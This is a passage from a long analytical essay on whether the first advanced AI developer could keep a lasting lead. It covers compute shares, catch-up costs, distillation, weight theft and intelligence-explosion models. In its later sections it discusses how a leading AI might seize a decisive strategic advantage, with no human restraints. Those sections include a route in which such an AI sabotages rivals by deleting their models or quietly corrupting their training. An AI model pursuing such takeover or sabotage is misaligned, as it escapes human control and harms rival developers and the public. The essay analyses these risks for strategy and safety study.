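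OpenAI's spending has moved a little in the direction Ord describes. In 2025 it split its computing power about evenly between inference and research, whereas in 2024 research took the larger share, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But OpenAI's total computing power more than quadrupled over the year, so the amount used for research also rose. Ord also allows that developers might use the extra inference to train better models, which would add to the cost of development and again favour large firms. Heavy inference also increases everyone's demand for chips, which could shut out small firms.

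### Whether anyone else can get the chips

An entrant with plenty of money still needs AI chips to be available to buy. The usual unit for comparing stocks of these chips is Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2025 if chips go into service three months after sale, or about 12 million if they take six. Dividing the September estimates for each developer by these totals gives the following shares.

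| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (90 per cent interval) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 5% |

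No developer is close to having most of the world's AI chips. The five together used between 38 and 51 per cent. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more. Even SpaceXAI, in fifth place, had about as much computing power as OpenAI had in April 2025, assuming OpenAI's grew steadily through the year. The list leaves out Chinese developers, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) doesn't yet cover.

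Training one model takes much less than any of these totals. If final training runs took the same proportion of OpenAI's research spending in 2025 as in 2024, they used about 5 per cent of its computing power, or roughly half a per cent of the world's. A single run that used all of this in three months would have occupied about 2 per cent of the world's chips while it lasted. Training the first advanced AI would leave no room for a second developer to do the same only if it took more than half of the world's chips, over twenty times that share.

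Computing power is becoming more concentrated, though. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's stock and quadruple their own computing power every year, while the world's total only triples. Together they would have about 80 per cent within five years. That would leave only about 20 per cent for everyone else, but there would still be two leading developers. OpenAI alone, starting from 11 per cent, would need more than five years at the same pace to reach half.

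Developers can run short of computing power long before any one of them has half of it. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic normally books its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded what it had booked, it bought another $5 billion worth at much higher short-term prices. Its longer commitments come to $895.4 billion, about half of which it expects to incur before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. An entrant that has booked nothing must pay the short-term price or build its own data centre, which takes about two years for one that draws a gigawatt of power.

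A developer can also rent a competitor's chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year in total. Colossus 1's capacity is about half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025. xAI planned to replace it with a large expansion elsewhere, but a weaker competitor might have taken the rent and stopped training leading models.

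The owners of the chips usually have reason to sell to several developers. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. Exclusive deals do exist. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, but OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon as well.

Skilled staff are also scarce because the work takes years to learn, so a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire from the leading developers. xAI's quick rise suggests that this has mostly made entry more expensive rather than impossible.

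### How many developers are near the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*. So by the strictest count, two developers are at the frontier.

A looser count includes more developers. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight points behind the best closed ones on the same index, or about four months. That is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that is close enough, there are at least three developers, since the strongest open-weight models come from other companies, such as DeepSeek in China. Google DeepMind is very probably a fourth. In May, Epoch AI judged it to be behind the top two at programming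 tasks that a model carries out on its own, but still competitive. Meta and SpaceXAI have the chips to join them, wherever their models rank now.

All of these counts are above one, but they describe the market before anyone has built an advanced AI, and the number of developers could fall if costs grow faster than revenue.

### A proven success attracts imitators

The main objection to the second premise is that people will repeat anything that has worked, however much it cost the first time. Andrew Critch and David Krueger make this objection in their 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). It also came up in replies to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who expected the first advanced AIs to resemble one another closely. One reader answered that training from scratch is bound to happen a second time once people have seen it succeed.

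One developer's success could persuade others to invest. In the entry example, development costs 30 and a second seller would earn 35. Before anyone has built an advanced AI, an investor might give the project an even chance of working. Expected earnings are then 17.5, so the investor stays out. After somebody succeeds, the investor might put the chance at 95 per cent. Expected earnings rise to a little over 33, which is more than the development cost, so the investor goes ahead.

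The first success may also make the second attempt cheaper. If development costs 50, the market has room for only one firm. But if 20 of that went on experiments that a follower can skip, the follower pays 30 and can make a profit. The rush to match GPT-4 is consistent with this, although GPT-4 cost far less than a first advanced AI might.

The objection makes a convincing case that others will want to build advanced AI too, but they may not be able to. The first developer might keep its success secret, or announce it without explaining how it was done. Even when everyone knows, mergers, governments or chip shortages could each leave only one developer.

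In the entry example, the two competitors have a strong reason to merge, because they earn 70 between them and a single owner of both would earn 100. Each could gain from a merger even if both were already profitable. Competition authorities can block an open merger, but companies have found other ways to combine. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, as well as agreeing to a licensing deal with it worth $650 million.

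A government could order developers to combine. All five companies in the table above are based in the United States, so a single American project could in principle replace five owners with one. It would still face foreign competitors, unless other states joined it or agreed not to compete. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as Meta's laboratory was using, but it is spread over many owners and sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. A Chinese developer trying to catch up would probably have to pool chips from several companies to train a comparable system.

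A chip shortage could stop other developers from building a second advanced AI, even if they had the money and wanted to. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a war, an accident or an export ban could cut off supply for a long time. If that happened soon after someone trained the first advanced AI, its owner would keep the chips it already had. Everyone else would be limited to the chips they already had and any they could persuade other owners to sell.

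## How long the first system would stay ahead

Even if only one developer can afford to build the first advanced AI, the price of building another starts to fall as soon as the first one exists. The fourth premise of the argument from cost is that the price falls slowly enough to matter. Testing this premise requires estimating the lead, which is the time a follower needs to catch up.

### How followers catch up

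A follower can wait for better algorithms and cheaper chips to lower the cost of training, or it can raise more money. It can also take the leader's ideas, model outputs or model weights.

The leader has little control over chip prices or what outside researchers discover, and its success makes it easier for rivals to raise money. It can try to keep its methods secret, but this seldom works for long. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho points out that researchers gossip, change jobs and work out methods from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked. Ho doubts that copying ideas can make up for a rival having only a tenth of the leader's computing power, partly because leaders copy from followers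 too.

Ho thinks followers gain more from distillation, or training on the leader's outputs. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models, and Ho reports that one of them, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens. He guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't remove it. The student model, which is trained on those outputs, also can't be too small. On a competition mathematics exam, R1 scored 80 per cent, a student with 32 billion parameters 73 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion 29 per cent.

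A leader can slow distillation by limiting who may use its best model, but then it loses customers. This would be a hard choice for the builder described in the argument from cost, because that builder has spent all it can afford and presumably needs the income.

Stealing the weights is the fastest way to catch up, because the thief pays nothing for training and needs only enough chips to run the model. The main defence is good security, which is largely up to the leader. A theft would create a second owner of advanced AI, though both owners would be running copies of the same model.

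### Waiting for the price to fall

Suppose the first advanced AI cost C to build, a follower has a budget of B, and the cost of building an equally capable system falls r-fold each year. After t years the cost is C/r^t. The follower can pay once this has fallen to B, which happens when

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r)

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Wait if the follower has half of C | Wait if it has a tenth | Wait if it has a hundredth |
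|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.25 years | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

If the follower's budget also grows, that growth multiplies the effect of falling costs. A follower whose budget doubles every year while costs fall threefold waits as long as one with a fixed budget and costs that fall sixfold. Cheaper chips also shorten the wait. By Epoch AI's figure, performance per dollar rises 49 per cent each year. Combined with a threefold gain from algorithms, that makes costs fall about 4.5-fold a year, which cuts the wait for a follower with a tenth of the money from 2.1 years to about 1.5.

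The formula gives short waits for the developers now closest to the frontier. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about nine tenths of OpenAI's computing power, and SpaceXAI had a little over a third. If computing power is a reasonable proxy for budget, then at r = 3 Google DeepMind would wait about a month and SpaceXAI about 11 months. Each would then need several months to train the model, unless it had already started.

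### How fast the cost falls

Most estimates of r cover only the computation needed for training, so any fall in chip prices reduces the cost further. For years the standard figure was about threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that studied language models from 2012 to 2023. In December 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the fall in computation between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

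The MIRI author found the least computation that anyone had used, by each date, to reach each of a series of scores on a general index of AI ability. That amount fell 16-fold a year for the typical score and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but the results for different scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. For example, one model from the Chinese company Alibaba came out seven and a half months after another, did better on tests and took about a tenth of the computation to train, which corresponds to a fall of roughly 40-fold a year. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

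Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from differences in what the two studies counted. The 2024 paper covered only the first stage of training, while the MIRI analysis also includes gains from the later stages, where developers have recently made a lot of progress. The MIRI figure also includes advantages that only a follower has, such as a leader's outputs to train on and the knowledge that the goal is achievable. Including these advantages makes the figure more useful for the fourth premise, which is about followers.

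Other differences make the MIRI figure look too high. Developers may tune newer models to the tests. Newer models also often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised both points in the comments. He also suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had made later savings look larger than they were. He withdrew that objection after the author left them out and the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. He agreed that threefold is too low for followers. Their final predictions for one level of ability over the year to September 2026 were similar, with Shah expecting a fall of about 13-fold and the author one of 20-fold.

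Also in December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate in another way. They assumed that

ability = k × log(training computation) + b

where k is how much ability extra computation buys and b is the quality of a developer's algorithms and data. The yearly rise in b, divided by k, gives the saving in computation. If b rises by one point a year and ten times more computation also buys one point, the saving is tenfold. If ten times more computation buys only half a point, the same rise in b is worth a hundredfold saving. The answer therefore depends heavily on k, which, as the MIRI author points out, they had to estimate from only 12 models, all in Meta's Llama series. In an appendix they also tried a method close to MIRI's and got a median of about tenfold, with results from twofold to 400-fold.

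Ho later reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Published estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though he acknowledged that his guess might change from day to day. At tenfold, a follower with a tenth of the money would wait one year to match the first system. The wait would be 3.3 years at twofold and seven months at 50-fold.

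Ho also noted that some improvements save more computation in larger training runs, which favours the leader. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6 times less computation than an older design in small runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A follower with a small budget gains less from such an improvement than the leader does, so it may have to wait longer than the formula predicts.

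DeepSeek-R1 shows that followers can also be much quicker. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are very rough for OpenAI's model, R1 took about a tenth of the training computation of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. R1 came out four months after o1's preview. If falling costs alone explained this, r would have to be 1,000. A better explanation is that OpenAI had not found the cheapest way to train such a model, and that DeepSeek gained a lot from knowing that reasoning models worked. R1 also didn't fully catch up with the leading models of the time.

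### How long recent leads have lasted

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Lags tend to be longer in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. On short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on short tasks but remained within that range on long attacks. The newest figure is a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3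 in October, from Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*.

| Ability tested | Date of finding | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
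| Cybersecurity index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached the followers' present level. The lead, as defined here, is how long followers will take to reach the leaders' present level, and it can be much longer. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure does not measure how long followers will take to reach that score.

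scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both quantities for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. On Epoch AI's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the usual backward-looking measure. But the trends suggested that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, only 8 to 11 months after its announcement. The same trends can be applied to the average gap of eight points that Epoch AI found in May. Moonshot's scores had been rising by about 14 points a year and those of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, by about 16. At those rates, eight points take six or seven months to make up, compared with the four months of the backward-looking measure.

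Open-weight developers are often not the leader's closest rivals. The top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Sometimes the new leader came from the same developer as the old one, so a company can lead for longer than any of its models. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, OpenAI held first place from August 2025 until Google took it in November. OpenAI regained it 23 days later and kept it for ten weeks. Google then led for two weeks, until OpenAI retook first place in March.

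Some of these changes may be statistical noise. In March OpenAI moved ahead by about one point, but the margin of error on each score spans about ten, so the leading companies were too close to rank reliably. Ho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in late 2025. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth-best model was about four months behind the best.

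Longer leads have happened. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and open-weight developers took more than a year to match it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, clearly improved on GPT-4, but it came out a year later. A count of leaders that starts in February 2024 leaves out most of the year between those two releases.

### One case: a simulated attack on a company network

In AISI's test The Last Ones, a model must break into a simulated company network and carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. The network has no defenders, so it is easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

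In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. Anthropic had announced it on 7 April and given access to only a limited group of outside organisations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, was the second model to finish. Measured from Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's release, Anthropic's lead on this test was 16 days.

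OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days as a response to Mythos Preview, since training alone takes months. The two companies must have been working towards similar abilities at the same time. When rivals with similar resources do this, the lead depends mostly on whose training run happens to finish first, and the formula for waiting until costs fall doesn't apply.

The true gap could be longer or shorter than the 16 days between the public dates. Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since 24 February, 58 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's staff presumably had early access to their own model too.

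A test that both models can finish also can't show which could have gone further, but it does show how far behind other models were. GLM-5.2, which came out in June and was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when AISI tested it, stalled at around the eleventh step. Anthropic had one close rival on this task and a long lead over everyone else. The close rival matters more for the fourth premise, because the first system is no longer the only one once another owner has a comparable system.

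### What the measurements miss

Rankings leave out models that developers haven't released. Epoch AI's May scores don't include Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimated at about 161, slightly above OpenAI's best model at 159. If that estimate is right, the published ranking had the wrong company in first place. If a developer kept the first advanced AI for internal use, the system would not appear in any ranking, and outsiders could go on believing that the race was close.

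The estimated gap also depends on the test. By scaling01's calculations, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights short programming tasks, but more than four months behind on Epoch AI's. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with those on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The public tests appear to understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch AI's four months would become nearly eight. Some of the difference may arise because outside companies host the open-weight models for private testing and may run them less well than the original developers do.

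Other evidence suggests a shorter lead. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best available American models on several important tests, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports. Moonshot's own list of tests included none on cybersecurity, so Amodei may still have been right. But the new open-weight models seem to be useful to customers as well as good at tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

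Past leads could also be a poor guide to future ones because the leader uses its own AI for research. In April 2026 Ho judged that this gave leading companies an advantage that was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and he expected the advantage to grow within a few years. Using AI this way could widen the gap even if the leader's share of computing power stayed the same.

### A short lead past an important threshold

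In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in which one AI, Sable, is far ahead of all others. On the book's website, they explain that they included only one AI that smart partly because a story with several would be harder to write. But they also think it realistic that one AI will cross an important threshold first. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and OpenAI's ChatGPT were each basically alone in their class when they came out, even though competitors were working on similar systems.

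Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.02, the reaction explodes. After 100 generations, 1,000 neutrons become about 130 in the first case and over 7,000 in the second. Two AI systems with similar scores could likewise have very different effects if, for example, only one of them could develop new technologies on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that such a threshold exists, but they say their argument doesn't depend on it. They expect several AIs to be about as dangerous as one, which is a claim about the fifth premise.

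A threshold makes a lead more dangerous, but not longer. A competitor at 0.98 needs only a small improvement to cross it too, and they acknowledge that other developers caught up with ChatGPT. The danger depends on how much the leading system can do before the next one crosses.

If the leading system spends that time improving itself, its lead will depend heavily on how long each round of improvement takes. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a leader extends its lead only if it can double its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a new model now takes about three to six months, so a leader four to seven months ahead could finish one or two rounds before a follower had an AI as capable as the first advanced one. The leader would then have a better system, and whether the two count as comparable depends on how much each round adds.

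## Whether a temporary lead could become permanent control

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader stopped everyone else from catching up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligent AI might well do this. It would first gain a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to allow complete world domination, and then use it to form a singleton.

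*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) gives a more exact version of Bostrom's definition, in which the leader can effectively counter every move its opponents could make. Either version requires much more than being the best AI in the world, because a system could outperform every other AI and still depend on a power company that can disconnect it.

To make its control permanent, the leader would also have to keep it as AI gets cheaper to build. If the cost of building a given system falls tenfold a year, a system that first cost $10 billion will cost $10 million three years later, and far more groups will be able to build one. The leader would have to stop all of them from doing so, or stay so far ahead that it could ignore them.

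### Whether a leader would take control

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) lists Bostrom's reasons why people might not use a decisive advantage: "bounded utility functions, non-maximizing decision rules, confusion and uncertainty, and coordination problems". That is, a government may want only so much power, and it may refuse to do some things however much it would gain. Its leaders may doubt that an attack would succeed, and they also need soldiers and officials willing to carry it out.

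An AI could lack all of these restraints. If its goal has no upper limit, more resources will always help it. It may judge its chances more accurately than a government could, and if all its copies share its goal, it doesn't need to win anyone's loyalty.

Wu accepts much of this, but objects that seizing power may not be the best way for an AI with several goals to serve them all. Training could also give an AI some of the restraints on Bostrom's list, such as a refusal to do certain things whatever the benefit. Whether developers can do this reliably is a question about alignment, the degree to which an AI pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and the length of the lead doesn't change the answer.

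Wu's other objections concern the first step, gaining the advantage. A leader may not know about rivals that work in secret. Turning a breakthrough into power also takes time. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. Meanwhile, rivals can defend themselves without matching the leader, and Wu thinks finding a defence usually takes less time than achieving domination.

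The nuclear example is weak evidence for either side. Wu takes it to show that the American advantage was too small. If so, we can learn little from it about an AI with a much larger advantage. If the United States could have won and chose not to try, its choice supports Bostrom's account of human restraint, but it gives no reason to expect the same restraint from an AI.

### How much a lead is worth

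Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how much more the leader can do than its rivals, and a lead in months doesn't measure this directly. Suppose that capability, in the sense of how much useful work a system can do, doubles every d months for both the leader and a follower. If the leader is L months ahead, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every half month |
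|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 8 | 64 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 128 | 16,384 |

If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.7 times as capable as the follower, which is an ordinary competitive advantage. If capability doubles every half month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

These ratios stay fixed while both sides double at the same steady rate. Faster growth turns a given head start into a larger ratio, but it doesn't by itself make that ratio increase over time. The ratio increases only if the leader's growth speeds up, so that at any moment it is growing faster than the follower.

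*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show how this could happen. A developer has a fixed stock of chips and one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the developer can make the AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. The next doubling takes three papers, which the two AIs write in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each one comes faster than the last, and in theory the number of AIs becomes infinite after eight months.

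If a follower starts three months later with the same chips and makes the same progress, then after six months the leader has 16 AIs and the follower has two. A month later the leader has 128 and the follower has four.

Eth and Davidson also consider a case in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take two months, three months, four and a half months and so on. A leader with the same three-month head start never gets more than one doubling ahead. The follower repeatedly catches up and stays level for longer each time.

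In both cases the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, leaked ideas, distillation or stolen weights could help the follower catch up even while the leader's progress was speeding up.

### Turning capability into power

In a January 2026 essay, Millidge argued that a leader could gain a decisive advantage only with a long lead, short cycles of self-improvement, good returns from each cycle, and a quick way to turn intelligence into power.

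If an AI's ability to improve itself rises in proportion to its intelligence, its growth is exponential. If it rises more slowly, each cycle adds relatively less and growth eventually levels off. Even then, the leader could level off far above its followers. Millidge thinks returns are probably less than proportional. Developers have to keep doubling the resources they put into training to get the same small reduction in a model's errors.

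Early accounts of self-improvement often assumed cycles of seconds to hours, because a computer chip performs billions of steps a second. Millidge notes that today's AI systems think far more slowly, at a few thousand tokens a second at most. Cycles could become much shorter if an AI could learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around its neural network instead of the network itself.

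A leader that became much more intelligent than its rivals would still have to act before they improved too. Millidge considers a cyberattack the quickest way to stop them. An AI with access to rival developers' computers could delete their models or add small errors that spoil training without anyone noticing. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage in cybersecurity, and they would have the help of an AI nearly as good as the attacker. But he suspects a superintelligent attacker would be very good at cyberattacks.

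Slower routes look less promising for a leader that is only months ahead. Elections are years apart, and earning enough money to hire away competitors' staff or buy up all the chips would probably take longer than the lead lasts.

Takahashi argues that even a large advantage in computing power might not be decisive. To be sure of beating its opponents, a system has to predict what they will do, and many prediction problems become exponentially harder as the number of variables grows. For example, if predicting each further step took ten times as much computation, a system with 64 times its rival's computing power could predict fewer than two steps further ahead. Takahashi concludes that a system would need overwhelming superiority to be sure of staying dominant.

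Even so, the leader might not need to predict everything its rivals do, since a successful cyberattack might depend on a single flaw that nobody else has found. Takahashi also allows that a system that got close to a decisive advantage by luck could make its position permanent if it gained the rest before the others caught up.

### Followers acting together

Without attacking anyone, the leader could also try to grow too large to challenge. A more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which make the AI more capable. Millidge compares this to strategy games like *Civilization*, where a large empire gains land, people and technology faster than a small one. A good player eventually becomes unstoppable against computer-controlled opponents, but human opponents see this coming and ally against whoever is ahead.

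The lead formula gives a rough estimate of how many followers such an alliance would need, assuming that their capabilities simply add up. If the leader has 1.7 times the capability of each follower, two followers together are stronger than the leader. If it has 64 times, the alliance would need more than 64 members, and far fewer developers than that are close to the frontier. Adding capabilities overstates an alliance's strength when the work requires one brilliant idea rather than many ordinary ones, and understates it when the followers only have to defend themselves.

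An alliance must also form in time. Its members have to realise that the leader is pulling ahead, which is difficult if the leader keeps its best system secret. They have to trust one another, even though some might be companies in rival countries. The leader could also offer one of them a good deal to stay out. Millidge acknowledges that alliances form more easily in games than in history, because players can talk instantly and mostly care only about winning.

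If no leader gains a decisive advantage early, Millidge expects several AIs to balance one another, possibly for a very long time. He sees one later chance for lasting control, when AIs begin to settle space. Great distances make an established settlement hard to conquer, so a system that kept its rivals from launching probes could end up with almost everything beyond Earth, even if it never defeated them on Earth itself.

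Millidge also points out that the measures that keep a badly made AI from taking over would keep a well-made one from disabling badly made rivals. This is awkward for people who would prefer one well-made AI.

### The debate of 2008

Many of these disagreements go back to a debate in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky thought one project's AI could improve itself quickly enough to leave the rest of the world behind. Since 2001 he had been writing about a "seed AI", which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an AI that would get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole economy and many projects to share the gains.

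Hanson's argument relied largely on the history of economic growth. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster, but no small group that started early had taken over the world, partly because others could copy and trade with it. He also expected AI to need an enormous amount of knowledge, which many people and firms would contribute. A project that worked alone would then fall behind those that bought and sold improvements.

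Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed much the same throughout those earlier accelerations, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would be improving its own ability to invent. He also doubted that projects with very different designs could make much use of each other's improvements.

Later developments have supported parts of both views. Today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and new methods spread quickly between developers with similar designs, much as Hanson expected. But a single general training method has produced a surprisingly wide range of abilities, which fits better with Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few powerful ideas. The main disagreement, about what happens when AI does most AI research, is still unresolved.

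### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Hanson and Yudkowsky had almost no data on how much AI could help improve AI. Researchers now have some, although they don't agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. In a research note published by METR (2026), two economists observe that some people use the term whenever AI contributes to better AI, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that AI doing more research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

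The important question for the lead is whether AI progress would keep speeding up without extra staff or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find.

Eth and Davidson express this balance as r, the number of times AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Once AI does all the research, each doubling in capability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days and that the follower starts 90 days after the leader.

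| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Leader's gain by the time the follower starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 300 days | 4-fold |
| 1 | The same | 150 days | 8-fold |
| 3 | 37% shorter | About 73 days | No limit in the model |

When r is 3, the doublings become so short that they all fit into the first 81 days, and the leader would reach physical limits before the follower had begun. When r is 0.7, the leader still gains a fourfold advantage, but that advantage then shrinks.

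Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 0.5 and 2 when the stock of chips is fixed. They start from studies of how quickly algorithms have improved, including one by Epoch AI on image recognition that gives about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raise the estimate to allow for new abilities and other gains that such studies miss. They then lower it because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which may explain much of their success.

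Long training runs could also slow progress, though developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is reasonably likely but far from certain. Their range for r includes values at which the leader keeps pulling further ahead and values at which its followers catch up.

Thorstad (2024) is much more sceptical in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is extraordinary, because growth would have to keep accelerating until AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Good ideas usually become harder to find, and progress eventually runs into physical limits such as the supply of energy. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm can run faster but the rest can't, the whole algorithm can never become more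 than ten times faster.

Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's model of growth, in which intelligence doubles after seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18. Bostrom got this result by assuming that a system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He defended this by supposing that computers' capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort had grown. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

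This is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but it doesn't show that progress in AI would fizzle out. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. In Eth and Davidson's model, progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the last. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because research that depends on slow experiments may not speed up much even with millions of AI researchers.

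His remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. Whether this rules out an explosion depends on how much each gain speeds up AI research. If every extra point on a test of ability made AI research 10 per cent more productive, a steady rise in scores would produce exponential growth in research productivity.

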